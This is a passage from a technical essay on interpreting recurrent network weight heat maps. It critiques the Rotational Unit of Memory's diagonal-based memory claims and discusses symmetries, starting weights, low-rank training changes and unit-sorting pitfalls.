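The two units always hold equal values, so only the sum of each row matters. A network with a perfect diagonal can therefore compute the same thing as one with an empty diagonal. Units with no path to the output are a second exception, because their incoming weights can take any values without changing what the network does. Fifty such units could add fifty bright diagonal cells to a heat map.

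These theorems don't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Phuong and Lampert's *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* constructs examples of feedforward ReLU networks, with layers that never get wider, in which only renumbering and positive rescaling preserve the function. This result doesn't settle the recurrent case. If a recurrent ReLU network's units stay above zero on all the inputs it receives, it behaves as a linear network, and many more changes preserve what it computes on those inputs.

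In an ordinary tanh or ReLU network with no duplicate or idle units, the diagonal is therefore safer to read than the rest of the matrix, but only in the sense that networks that compute the same function have the same diagonal entries. What those entries imply about memory is still an open question.

### Linear networks

In a linear network, every invertible S is allowed. Let

```
W = | 0.7  0.2 |
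    | 0.2  0.7 |
```

and track the sum and the difference of the two units instead of the units themselves. At each step without input, the sum shrinks by a factor of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the difference by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. In these coordinates the matrix is diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and the cross-connections have gone. The same change turns a matrix with 0.9 in both off-diagonal cells and nothing on the diagonal into one with 0.9 and −0.9 on the diagonal and nothing elsewhere.

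So we can't infer what a linear network computes from how its weights are divided between diagonal and off-diagonal entries. Every change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues and therefore their sum, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries (1.4 in the first example). Albertini and Sontag cite the classical result that if a linear network passes the controllability test and its counterpart for outputs, the outputs determine W, U and V up to an invertible matrix S.

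Fewer matrices are equivalent when the network has noise. The one-way chains with gains of 1 and 2 are the same linear network in different coordinates, with the four units scaled by 1, 2, 4 and 8. They give identical outputs without noise once the readout is adjusted, but with equal noise in every unit their total memory was 2.08 and 3.3 respectively, because rescaling the units also changes the signal's size relative to the noise. Rotating the coordinates leaves equal, independent noise unchanged, so the distributed shift register of White and colleagues had exactly the same memory function as the plain chain.

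A tanh network with small activity is nearly linear. At an input of 0.01, tanh differs from its input by about one part in 30,000, so a rotated copy of the network would give almost the same outputs. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) separates exact symmetries from changes that merely preserve behaviour on one task. For tanh networks, the exact symmetries do not include arbitrary rotations.

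### Diagonal by design

State-space language models, such as the Mamba family, carry information along the text with a recurrence that is linear in the hidden state. The nonlinear steps come before and after the recurrence. In many of these models, the designers restrict the recurrent matrix to be diagonal.

Almost every N×N matrix has N distinct eigenvalues, and a change of coordinates makes any such matrix diagonal if we allow complex numbers. A fixed linear recurrence can therefore use a diagonal matrix with almost no loss of generality in principle. With 400 units, one step then takes 400 multiplications instead of 160,000. The product of two diagonal matrices is also diagonal, so a computer can combine many steps with little computation and process a long text in parallel.

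The plain shift matrix is one of the exceptions that no change of coordinates makes diagonal. But if we add 0.0001 in the top right corner, the matrix has four distinct eigenvalues of size 0.1, so it can be made diagonal. An input then returns to unit 1 after four steps at a ten-thousandth of its original size, which hardly matters. However, the diagonal form needs large readout weights. If each diagonal unit receives the input with weight 1, recovering the oldest input takes weights of size 250.

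In Mamba, the diagonal entries depend on the current input. This makes the restriction to diagonal matrices more serious, because a single change of coordinates generally can't make a whole collection of different matrices diagonal. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, so they can't represent operations whose order matters, such as swapping the first two of three items and swapping the last two.

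A bright diagonal in such a model comes from its design, not from training. The values on the diagonal are more informative because they are the eigenvalues and determine how quickly each unit forgets.

### Are single units the natural coordinates?

Tanh and ReLU act on each unit separately, so they single out the units as coordinates for the calculation. But a unit need not have a meaning a person could name. Anthropic (2023) concluded that single neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, since many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

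*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained versions of that image network, InceptionV1, with ordinary architectural improvements and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one thing.

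The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

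*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output, not only what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name John for both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's calculations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activity into simpler parts.

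However, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that in several kinds of language model, even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently respond to others. This may be compatible with Shone and Dunlap's result, since a neuron can respond to many inputs and still add only one concept at a time.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is a good reason to doubt that readable neurons make a large model readable as a whole. It isn't a test of whether each neuron has one job, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

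The language-model neurons in this dispute are mostly hidden units in a transformer's feedforward layers. The model computes them afresh for each token, and they don't feed their values back to themselves, whereas a recurrent unit has to help carry information through time. The rotation blocks and Ming and colleagues' measurements on recurrent text models are more direct evidence about how units carry information through time, and both count against reading the hidden state one unit at a time.

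## Heat maps of one trained network: the Rotational Unit of Memory

In 2017, Dangovski, Jing and Soljačić published a heat map of a trained network's weights and read the network's memory directly from its bright diagonal. They also reported how well the network performed, so we can compare their reading with its behaviour.

The Rotational Unit of Memory (RUM) changes its hidden state mainly by rotating it. The matrix in the heat maps helps determine the rotation. It doesn't multiply the hidden state to produce the next one, as W does in the simplest recurrent network. The hand-built patterns therefore don't have the same meanings here, and we have to work out what a diagonal does in this unit.

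### One step of the unit

At each step the network computes

```
τ_t = W h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b                  memory target
ε_t = E x_t + e                                embedded input
R_t = (R_{t-1})^λ · Rotation(ε_t, τ_t)         rotation
c_t = f(ε_t + R_t h_{t-1})                     candidate state
h_t = u_t · h_{t-1} + (1 − u_t) · c_t          new state
```

The embedded input ε_t is the current input written as a list of N numbers. The memory target τ_t is also a list of N numbers and depends on both the input and the previous hidden state. Rotation(ε_t, τ_t) is the matrix that turns the direction of ε_t into the direction of τ_t within the plane that contains both, leaving vectors perpendicular to that plane unchanged. The function f is usually ReLU. The update gate u_t works as in a GRU and has its own recurrent matrix. The network can optionally rescale h_t to a fixed length after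 every step.

Take three units, with embedded input (1, 0, 0), target (0, 2, 0) and previous state (0.5, 0.2, 0.9). The embedded input and the target are at right angles, so the rotation is a quarter turn in the plane of units 1 and 2:

```
previous state:           (0.5,  0.2,  0.9)
after the rotation:       (−0.2, 0.5,  0.9)
plus the embedded input:  (0.8,  0.5,  0.9)
with every gate at 0.5:   (0.65, 0.35, 0.9)
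```

ReLU changes nothing here because all three of its inputs are positive. The target's length of 2 has no effect either, since the rotation depends only on directions.

The switch λ controls whether rotations accumulate. R_t is the current step's rotation when λ = 0 and the product of all the rotations so far when λ = 1. If the next step produced the same quarter turn, the network would apply a quarter turn again with λ = 0 and a half turn with λ = 1.

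With λ = 1, the network carries R_t as a second memory alongside the hidden state. For 50 units, R_t is a 50 × 50 orthogonal matrix specified by 1,225 independent angles, while the hidden state has 50 numbers. R_t adds no trained weights, so no heat map of the weights can show its contents.

### The pictures and the three inferences

The 2017 preprint by Dangovski and colleagues discusses heat maps from two networks. One has 50 units and λ = 1, and learned associative recall on strings of 25 letter-digit pairs. The other has 2,000 units and λ = 0, and learned to predict the next character of the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Both pictures show a diagonal, from which the preprint draws three conclusions:

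- Each diagonal entry activates a distinct neuron, so each neuron plays an important role in learning.
- The network uses the capacity of its hidden state almost completely, and may be close to the theoretical optimum for recurrent networks.
- The diagonal and the entries around it probably encode grammar and vocabulary, along with links between parts of the language.

The preprint leaves some doubt about which matrix each picture shows. It joins the recurrent weights for the gate and for the target into one table, and its equations list the gate first. According to the text, block 1 produces the target in the recall network and block 2 has a fainter diagonal, but in the Penn Treebank network block 2 produces the target. Whichever numbering is right, the recall network has a diagonal in its gate weights too. A diagonal entry there lets a unit's own value influence how much of that value the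 unit keeps, which is separate from choosing a rotation.

The diagonal was probably not there before training. According to the 2019 journal version by Dangovski and colleagues, the weights started out orthogonal. In a random orthogonal 50 × 50 matrix, entries typically have a size of about 0.14, on the diagonal and off it, and no entry can exceed 1. The colour scale of the 2019 heat map has labels at −5, −1 and 3, so training seems to have made some weights much larger. (The scale's midpoint is at −1 instead of zero, which makes it harder to tell positive weights from negative ones by eye.)

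### What a diagonal does in this unit

If W is c times the identity matrix, with c positive, and the input and offsets add nothing to the target, then the target points in the same direction as the previous state. The rotation turns the embedded input's direction into the previous state's direction, and it turns the previous state onward by the same angle. With λ = 0, a state 40 degrees from the embedded input ends up 80 degrees from it, before the network adds the embedded input. With this diagonal, the network thus turns the old state away from the new input by the angle between them.

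The sign of the diagonal changes this operation. If the old state is at right angles to the embedded input, a positive c turns it to point directly away from the input, and a negative c turns it to point along the input. Neither version of the paper mentions the sign when interpreting the diagonal. The absolute size of the entries matters less than it appears to in a heat map, because doubling W, W_x and b together doubles the target's length but leaves every rotation unchanged.

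How closely the target follows the old state depends on the size of the diagonal relative to everything else that feeds the target. Suppose each diagonal entry is ten times as large as a typical entry around it, and the other entries are random. In a network of 50 units, Wh then points about 35 degrees from h, so the target roughly follows the old state. In a network of 2,000 units, the angle is about 77 degrees, because each row has 1,999 faint entries that together outweigh the bright one. The two heat maps would have the same contrast, but in the larger network the target would depend only weakly on the old state's direction.

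A single number can measure this. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) uses a diagonal dominance ratio, which is the absolute value of the sum of the diagonal entries divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. For a multiple of the identity matrix, the ratio is √N, or 7.1 for 50 units. For a random matrix, it is typically around 1/√N, or 0.14. Neither RUM paper reports such a number, so readers can judge only by the visible contrast.

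Park's own network, which isn't recurrent, shows how a diagonal can arise for reasons unrelated to what a network stores. It has 48 blocks, each of which adds a correction to the vector passing through it. The product of a block's output and input matrices is a 48 × 48 matrix, and its diagonal is negative in all 48 blocks. The ratios run from 1.76 to 3.28, compared with at most 0.58 when Park multiplied matrices from different blocks. A second network that Park trained on the same data had the same pattern.

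Park's explanation is that training is stable when a block keeps signals at about the same size. Adding a correction unrelated to the input would make signals larger, so the correction has to subtract a little of the input. If each ReLU is also active half the time, the diagonal entries must have a negative sum, whatever the block has learned to compute. The derivation doesn't apply to a RUM, which rotates its state instead of adding a correction in this way. But the diagonal in a RUM could have a similar cause, in which case it would reflect how the network trained rather than what it remembers.

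### Does the diagonal show a full hidden state?

The claim about distinct neurons is true only in a weak sense. The diagonal entry in row i passes unit i's value to the ith entry of the target, so each entry involves a different unit. But a cyclic shift matrix also connects each unit to a different entry, and its diagonal is empty. A bright diagonal entry also doesn't show whether its unit is active or duplicates another, since idle and duplicate units can have bright entries too.

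The claim about capacity has the same problem on a larger scale. A multiple of the identity looks the same whether the hidden states it acts on occupy five dimensions or fifty. (In a plain linear network with input to one unit, the identity matrix holds only a running total.)

In a simplified RUM, a perfect diagonal even limits how many dimensions the state can reach. This version omits f and the rescaling, starts from a hidden state of zero, and gives all units the same gate value at each step. If W is a multiple of the identity, the target is a mixture of the old state and the vector W_x x_t + b. The rotation can then change the old state only by adding multiples of the old state, that vector and the embedded input. Each distinct input symbol therefore adds at most two new directions. Penn Treebank text has 50 different characters, so a hidden state of 2,000 units would stay within 100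 dimensions.

The real network has ReLU and separate gate values for each unit. Both can push the state into more dimensions, so the network may well use many more than 100 dimensions. But the extra dimensions would not come from the diagonal, and a matrix with strong off-diagonal weights would supply new directions more readily. Researchers have to record the network's hidden states to find out how many dimensions it uses.

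The recall task doesn't require a full hidden state either. In the 25-pair version, each of 25 letters appears exactly once, so the network has to remember 25 digits, one per letter, or about 83 bits. It has 50 units and the 1,225 angles of R_t to store them.

### Does it encode grammar?

Dangovski and colleagues hedge their claim about grammar and vocabulary with "probably", and nothing in the heat maps supports it. They note in the preprint that the diagonal is not specific to one task. It also appears in the recall network, which was trained only on random letters and digits and had no grammar to learn, so the diagonal alone can't be evidence of grammar.

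The values of the weights might still encode something about language. To show this, researchers would have to connect particular weights to particular predictions, for example by changing a group of weights and checking whether the network got worse at closing quotation marks but not at spelling common words. The preprint describes no such test. Its figure caption says that the diagonal "signifies the sequential learning of the model", a description that could apply to any trained recurrent network.

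### The narrower reading of 2019

In the journal version, Dangovski and colleagues keep the heat map of the recall network but interpret it more cautiously. They write that the diagonal suggests that the model "learns how to rotate the hidden state" by observing the sequence that the hidden state encodes. They drop the claims about near-complete capacity and grammar. A text search of the article's PDF still finds the old passage on capacity, but only because the figure contains hidden fragments of the preprint.

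The calculation above partly supports the new reading. If W were zero, the target would depend only on the current input, and each symbol would always produce the same rotation. A large W makthe rotation depend on the hidden state, and therefore on earlier inputs. However, any large W would do this, with or without a diagonal.

The article also says that the heat map shows the benefit of associative memory, meaning the rotations that the network accumulates when λ = 1. This claim is harder to accept because the preprint's Penn Treebank network, which had λ = 0 and accumulated no rotations, also shows a diagonal in its picture.

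The rotation angles themselves are better evidence for the narrower reading. Dangovski and colleagues recorded the cosine of the angle between embedded input and target at each of the 53 steps of the recall task. In a network with λ = 0 that failed the task, the cosines were small and clustered towards 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees. In a network with λ = 1 that succeeded, they were spread much more widely, and at one or two steps the network hardly rotated its state at all. These measurements describe what the networks do when they run, but they also have limits. Each value is an average over a batch of sequences, which hides any differences between sequences, and the two networks differ in λ as well as in success.

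### The comparison with other networks

The article adds that none of the baseline models had a diagonal in their weights. That would be informative if some of those baselines had solved the task, but all the ones that the team trained had failed. The accuracies were:

| Network | 15 pairs | 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 25.6% | 20.5% |
| GRU | 21.5% | 17.6% |
| GORU (gated, with an orthogonal matrix) | 21.8% | 18.9% |
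| EURNN (orthogonal, without gates) | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| RUM, λ = 0 | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| RUM, λ = 1, state rescaled to length 1 | 100% | 83.7% |
| RUM, λ = 1, no rescaling | 100% | 100% |

The RUM that scored 83.7% also reached a perfect score with longer training. The failed networks scored above the 10% expected from guessing digits at random, but they may not have linked any letters to digits. A network that always answered with the most common digit in the string would score about 24% with 15 pairs and 21% with 25.

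The most useful comparison in the table is between the two RUMs, λ = 0 and λ = 1. Both have the same number of hidden units and 13,000 trained parameters, with W in the same place, but the first fails at recall and the second is perfect. They differ in the accumulated rotation R_t, which is not part of the hidden state. The recall result is therefore poor evidence that the diagonal, or a well-used hidden state, explains the success.

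The baselines' lack of a diagonal doesn't show that they didn't use their hidden states, either. As the GRU equation showed, a gate can copy a unit's old value without using the recurrent weights. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) measured how strongly each unit of a GRU depends on the earlier values of all the units. With standard starting weights, units depended much more on themselves than on one another. Those weights are random and have no bright diagonal, so a heat map of them would not show this. The pattern did not hold with much larger recurrent weights.

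The preprint attributes the LSTM's failure at recall to insufficient memory capacity, but later work gives reason to doubt such explanations. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) tested recurrent networks that could recall 32 pairs with at least 99% accuracy. The same designs scored about 2% when they had to find 4 pairs among distracting symbols, at every length tested. A shortage of capacity can't explain that failure, because the designs had room for eight times as many pairs.

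The LSTM baseline may also have failed because it was poorly tuned. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained networks on a harder recall task in more than 3,000 runs. Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and close to perfect in a narrow range that an earlier study had missed. Dangovski and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.001 for recall by a search, and tried three rates for the copy task. An LSTM differs from Mamba and may fail at recall for other reasons, but a handful of learning rates can't rule out that a better-tuned LSTM would have succeeded.

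### The control with fixed weights

The 2019 article does include one experiment that intervenes on the weights. Dangovski and colleagues trained a RUM on the copy task with a delay of 500 steps, but held fixed the weights that produce the target and the embedded input. This RUM learned extremely slowly, while ordinary RUMs reached 100% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the network needs to learn how to control its rotation angles.

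That seems right, and the experiment is stronger evidence than the heat map because it compares behaviour with and without learning in these weights. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the diagonal, because it fixed W together with the input weights for the target and for the embedded input, and any of them could be responsible. It also used a different task from the one in the 2019 heat map.

The results for ordinary RUMs on the copy task are another reason to doubt that success requires a full hidden state. In the preprint, a network with 100 units and λ = 1 learned much faster than one with 250 units and λ = 0, and both eventually solved the task.

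### Scores on real text

If the diagonal showed that a RUM uses its hidden state almost completely, we might expect the network to get more out of each unit than an LSTM does. The Penn Treebank scores, where a lower number of bits per character is better, don't bear this out:

| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUM | 1,000 | 2.4 million | 1.302 |
| RUM | 1,400 | 4.5 million | 1.284 |
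| RUM | 2,000 | 8.9 million | 1.280 |
| LSTM | 1,000 | 4.5 million | 1.240 |

The 2,000-unit RUM has the same settings as the network in the preprint's heat map. The team's own LSTM scored better with half as many units and about half as many parameters. Increasing the RUM from 1,400 to 2,000 units nearly doubled its parameters but improved its score by only 0.004, so the extra 600 units had very little effect on the predictions.

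These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that the design is close to a theoretical optimum, although prediction scores are an indirect test of capacity. A network can fill its hidden state with information that doesn't help predict the next character, and larger networks overfit more easily.

The best result came from a hybrid of two LSTMs of 700 units that pass information through a slower RUM of 1,000 units. It scored 1.189 with 11.2 million parameters. A similar hybrid made only of LSTMs scored 1.190 with 7.2 million. According to the preprint, the RUM inside the first hybrid activates almost all its neurons because of its diagonal structure. But the Penn Treebank heat map that the preprint discusses comes from the plain 2,000-unit RUM.

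RUMs did better on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. Reading word by word, a RUM with λ = 0 averaged 73.2%, compared with 58.2% for the team's GRU and 56.0% for its LSTM. The heat maps don't explain why RUMs have an advantage in question answering but not in plain language modelling, since the preprint treats the diagonal as common to all tasks.

### Missing controls

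Several further comparisons would show whether the diagonal has anything to do with memory. Neither version of the paper reports them:

- **The failed RUM.** A heat map of the λ = 0 network that failed at recall would be the easiest check. If that network also has a diagonal, the diagonal can't be what separates success from failure.
- **A different network that succeeds.** The fast-weights network of Ba and colleagues scored 100% on 15 pairs, and another design, WeiNet, scored 100% on 25. The article takes both results from earlier papers and doesn't discuss the weights of either network.
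- **Repeated training.** Each interpretation rests on a picture of one trained network, with no indication of how much the pattern varies between runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) shows how researchers can do more. It plots only the weights among units with an identified role, sorts some of them, and compares networks trained on several versions of a task. The same arrangement, with excitation within two groups of units and inhibition between them, appears across these networks.
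- **Training with and without the diagonal.** Subakan and Smaragdis (2017), in *Diagonal RNNs in Symbolic Music Modeling*, trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with full recurrent matrices and with diagonal ones. The diagonal versions had the better best score in 18 of 24 comparisons, and most of the exceptions were on one dataset. For a RUM, researchers could train one network with only the diagonal of W and another with the diagonal fixed at zero. If both learned recall equally well, the diagonal would be neither necessary nor special.
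- **Tests on the trained network.** Setting the diagonal to zero after training would show whether the network relies on it, and recording the hidden states would show how many dimensions they occupy.

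## Trained weights compared with starting weights

Trained weights partly reflect the weights the network started with. A pattern counts as learned only if it was absent or clearly weaker before training, so a heat map of trained weights is hard to interpret without one of the starting weights. Some networks start with a diagonal, but the RUM started from orthogonal weights, so training probably produced its diagonal.

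### A diagonal that was there from the start

Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, started ReLU networks with the identity matrix as W and all offsets at zero. They did this to keep the error signal from shrinking or growing during training. Before any training, such a network copies its hidden state at every step and adds the effect of the new input, and a heat map of its W already shows a perfect diagonal.

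Training may hardly change the diagonal of the recurrent weight matrix. In one test, networks of 100 units read the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time. The network whose recurrent matrix started as the identity had an error rate of 3%, compared with 34% for an LSTM. The identity network did best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ and a gradient limit of 1, and it trained for at most a million updates. If the limit applied to the gradients of the weights, no weight could have moved by more than 0.01, so every diagonal entry would have ended between 0.99 and 1.01.

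Le and colleagues started with 0.01 times the identity matrix for a speech task that needs only a short memory, because starting with the full identity made training slow and gave worse results. On a colour scale from −1 to 1, that 0.01 diagonal would be almost invisible.

A pattern present before training can still be useful afterward. Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, set each unit's self-connection to 1 before training and report that these strong self-connections helped the trained networks sustain their activity. A strong diagonal in the trained weight matrix of such a network may well support its memory without being evidence of what the network learned.

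### A random start plus a small change

Most networks start from random weights. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, split the trained matrix into two parts:

```
W = W_0 + ΔW
```

W_0 contains the starting weights and ΔW the change made by training. The team trained tanh networks of 256 units on three tasks:

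- a flip-flop task with two channels;
- a decision task with two noisy signals and a cue, in which the network reports whether the cued signal was positive or negative on average;
- a comparison task with two pulses separated by a delay, in which the network later reports which pulse was larger.

The starting weights were random with a typical size of g/√N, so g sets their strength. Training could change every weight.

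Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Schuessler and colleagues kept only the largest pieces of ΔW, left W_0 intact and measured the loss. When the networks started from zero weights, two pieces were enough for the flip-flop task, four for the decision task and six for the comparison task. When they started from strong random weights (g = 0.9), fewer than ten of the 256 pieces brought the loss close to zero on all three tasks.

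It is easier to see why the change has such a low rank in a linear network with one input and one output that starts from W = 0 and must bring its output to a target value. At first, training changes the weight from unit j to unit i in proportion to unit i's readout weight times unit j's input weight. Every row of ΔW is then a multiple of the vector of input weights, so ΔW has rank 1. More inputs and outputs add more such products, but the tasks have only a few of each.

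A random start changes which products appear, because signals also travel along the paths already in W_0. ΔW therefore depends on W_0. For the linear network, the theory predicts that a random start multiplies the final change by 1 − g² and the training time by (1 − g²)². With g = 0.6, the change would be 64% as large as without a random start, and training would take 41% as long.

The theory also predicts that shuffling the entries of W_0 after training, while leaving ΔW unchanged, reduces the output to about 41% of its target when g = 0.6. The theory's estimates are first-order, and the simulations followed them only roughly. Shuffling W_0 also badly damaged performance in the three nonlinear tasks, unless the random starting weights were very weak. So a plot of ΔW shows what training changed, but not a mechanism that works without W_0.

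### Why a trained matrix can look random

In a network of 256 units with g = 0.9, a typical starting weight has a magnitude of 0.056. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix of strength 1, meaning that it maps a unit vector in its input direction to a unit vector in its output direction. This changes each of the 65,536 entries of W by only about 0.004, a fourteenth of a typical starting weight, so a heat map of W would look like noise.

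The small changes add up because they are coordinated. If the hidden state lies along the piece's input direction, ΔW contributes 1 along the output direction. If W_0 is unrelated to the piece, it maps the same state to a vector of length 0.9 in an essentially random direction, with a component of only about 0.056 along the output direction. ΔW therefore has about 18 times the effect of W_0 in the direction that matters for the task.

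The same problem affects estimates of rank. Schuessler and colleagues also trained a two-layer LSTM, with 256 units per layer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they left W_0 intact, they needed only ten components of ΔW to reach the final accuracy. When they truncated W itself, they had to keep more than half of the full rank to come close to that accuracy. Someone with only the trained matrix might conclude that the network had learned to use most of its hidden dimensions, even though much of that rank came from the random starting weights.

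A low-rank change may work less well on harder tests. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to find a reward on a track by adding up their own movements. With only five pieces of W, the networks collected over 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but they needed at least 224 pieces to collect more than 99%, and more than 128 to stop accurately at unfamiliar speeds. The weaker pieces corrected errors. After a sudden change of speed, the network's estimate of its position was wrong for one step and then recovered, but it did not recover properly if the researchers had removed these pieces.

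Hawes and Nolan cut down all of W, which removes starting weights along with learned ones, so their result is compatible with a low-rank ΔW. Their result does suggest that the number of pieces a network needs depends on how demanding the test is. Schuessler and colleagues tested their networks on the tasks used in training and counted a loss below 5% of its initial value as success.

### Ordering units by when they peak

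A chain of connections can be hard to see in a weight matrix if the units are not numbered in the chain's order. In *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, Orhan and Pitkow (2019) used the units' activity to order them, then compared trained networks with untrained ones.

The networks started from a scaled identity matrix or a scaled random orthogonal matrix. Networks of 100 units learned the adding problem with 750 steps, and networks of 25 units learned to recognise handwritten digits from pixels in a fixed scrambled order. Each combination of task and type of starting matrix had 594 runs, which varied the learning rate, the scale of the starting matrix and the random seed. The analysis included only runs that reached less than half the loss of a random baseline.

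The method has three steps:

1. Give the network a single pulse of input and let it run for 100 steps without any more.
2. Number the units by the time of their peak activity, breaking ties at random.
3. For each distance i − j, average the weights from unit j to unit i.

A pure chain would give a single spike at a distance of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The trained networks had a broader, asymmetric bump with its maximum at a positive distance, so units that peaked earlier tended to excite those that peaked later more strongly than the reverse. The bump was much weaker in untrained networks with orthogonal starting weights, and absent in those that started from the identity matrix, which has no weights between different units. Comparing trained and untrained networks in this way gives better evidence of learning than a heat map of one trained network.

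Orhan and Pitkow also measured how far each trained matrix was from being normal, with an index introduced by Henrici:

```
d(W) = √( sum of squared entries − sum of squared absolute eigenvalues )
```

The index is zero for every normal matrix, including both kinds of starting matrix. After training, the means and standard errors were:

| Starting matrix | Adding problem, 100 units | Scrambled digits, 25 units |
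|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2.33 ± 1.02 | 1.01 ± 0.12 |
| Orthogonal | 2.74 ± 0.07 | 2.72 ± 0.08 |

For comparison, a pure chain with weights of 1 has an index of 9.9 with 100 units and 4.9 with 25. The index can also be positive without a chain; adding independent random weights of size 0.03 to a 100-unit identity matrix would give an index of about 2.1. Orhan and Pitkow acknowledge that the index doesn't show which structure produced it, which is why they sorted the units.

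The chain's role in memory is less clear. The adding problem needs only a running total, and neither task requires the network to reproduce a sequence. The copy task does, but no run that started from an identity or orthogonal matrix reached the success criterion on it, while 46 of the 462 runs that started with a chain did. That suggests a chain is useful for copying, at least as a starting point, but it doesn't show that training would build one for that purpose.

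When the researchers sorted the recurrent matrices of a trained LSTM, only the matrix for the candidate values had the asymmetric bump. In the matrices for the three gates, the average weight rose or fell fairly steadily with i − j, which Orhan and Pitkow interpret as a sign that individual units hold their values for longer.

### Ordering units by what they respond to

Units can be sorted by properties other than their time of peak activity. Bi and Zhou trained networks of 256 units on timing tasks, one of which required the network to respond at the right moment and in the right place. They sorted the units by peak time and grouped them by preferred location. Among units that preferred the same location, weights from earlier to later units were positive on average, and weights in the other direction were negative. Units also excited the next units in the sequences for nearby locations and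 inhibited the next units in the sequences for distant ones.

Bi and Zhou describe this structure as several chains side by side, in which progress along a chain tracks time and the choice of chain stores the location. A single ordering by peak time would have mixed the chains. However, some of the sequential activity may come from the starting weights. Bi and Zhou say that it was induced by the random starting weights they used between different units. Sorting the untrained networks in the same way would show how much of the asymmetry was present before training.

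Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, trained networks of 100 units to remember the angles of two lines shown one after the other. W started as an orthogonal matrix. At any given time, most units responded to the angle of only one of the lines. The researchers grouped the units by line and compared their preferred angles. Within each group, units with similar preferences excited one another and units with different preferences inhibited one another, an arrangement that can hold an angle steady. Connections between the groups did not follow this pattern.

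Many units changed their preferences when the second line appeared. A unit that stored the first angle during the first delay did not always store it during the second, so the groups and their order changed even though W stayed the same. Cueva and colleagues argue that this change protects the first angle from being overwritten, because both lines enter through the same input weights. A single matrix can therefore contain several overlapping patterns, but each appears only when the units are sorted in the right order, so no single heat map would show them all.

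### How sorting can create a pattern

If we use the weights to choose the order of the units, even random weights can look like a chain. For example, in a network of 100 units with independent random weights of typical size 0.1, we can start at any unit and repeatedly move to the unvisited unit that the current one excites most, until we have visited them all. The links along this path have an average weight of about 0.21. If we number the units in this order, these links form a band beside the diagonal that is about twice as strong as a typical weight.

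Ordering units by their activity is safer, but the activity comes from the same weights. A unit often peaks late because units that peaked earlier excited it, so sorting by peak time tends to place positive weights on the forward side even in a random network. This is probably why Orhan and Pitkow found a weak bump in their untrained orthogonal networks. The evidence for learning is how much larger the bump is after training. To measure that difference, researchers need to sort the untrained networks by the same procedure, using those networks' own activity.

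Plots of activity have a related problem. If we record random noise from 100 units and sort them by peak time, the peaks form a neat diagonal. A standard check is to choose the order from one set of trials and plot the activity from another. The diagonal remains only if the units peak in a similar order in both sets.

This check is less informative about the weights, because they are the same in both sets of trials. It can show that the order is a stable property of the network, but an untrained network can have a stable order too. A claim that training built a chain therefore needs both this check and a comparison with the starting weights.

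*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* reports a further test, in which cutting off the input noise to one of the two groups of units visible in the sorted weights stopped the network from switching between states. Cutting off the noise to units outside the groups did not stop the switching.

Sorting can also miss a real chain, such as the distributed shift register that White and colleagues described, which no ordering of single units would reveal. Finding such a chain takes a change of coordinates, such as the one that gives the Schur form.

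### What an average can hide

The bump that Orhan and Pitkow found appears in weights averaged within each network and then across many networks. In a network of 100 units, 99 weights lie at a distance of 1. If ten of them are 0.5 and the rest are zero, their average is about 0.05, the same as if all 99 were 0.05. A network with a few strong links could store information very differently from one with weak links throughout.

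Averaging over networks adds to the problem. Suppose each unit mainly excites the next unit in one network, and the unit five places along in another. The average of their weights has links at both distances, which is true of neither network.

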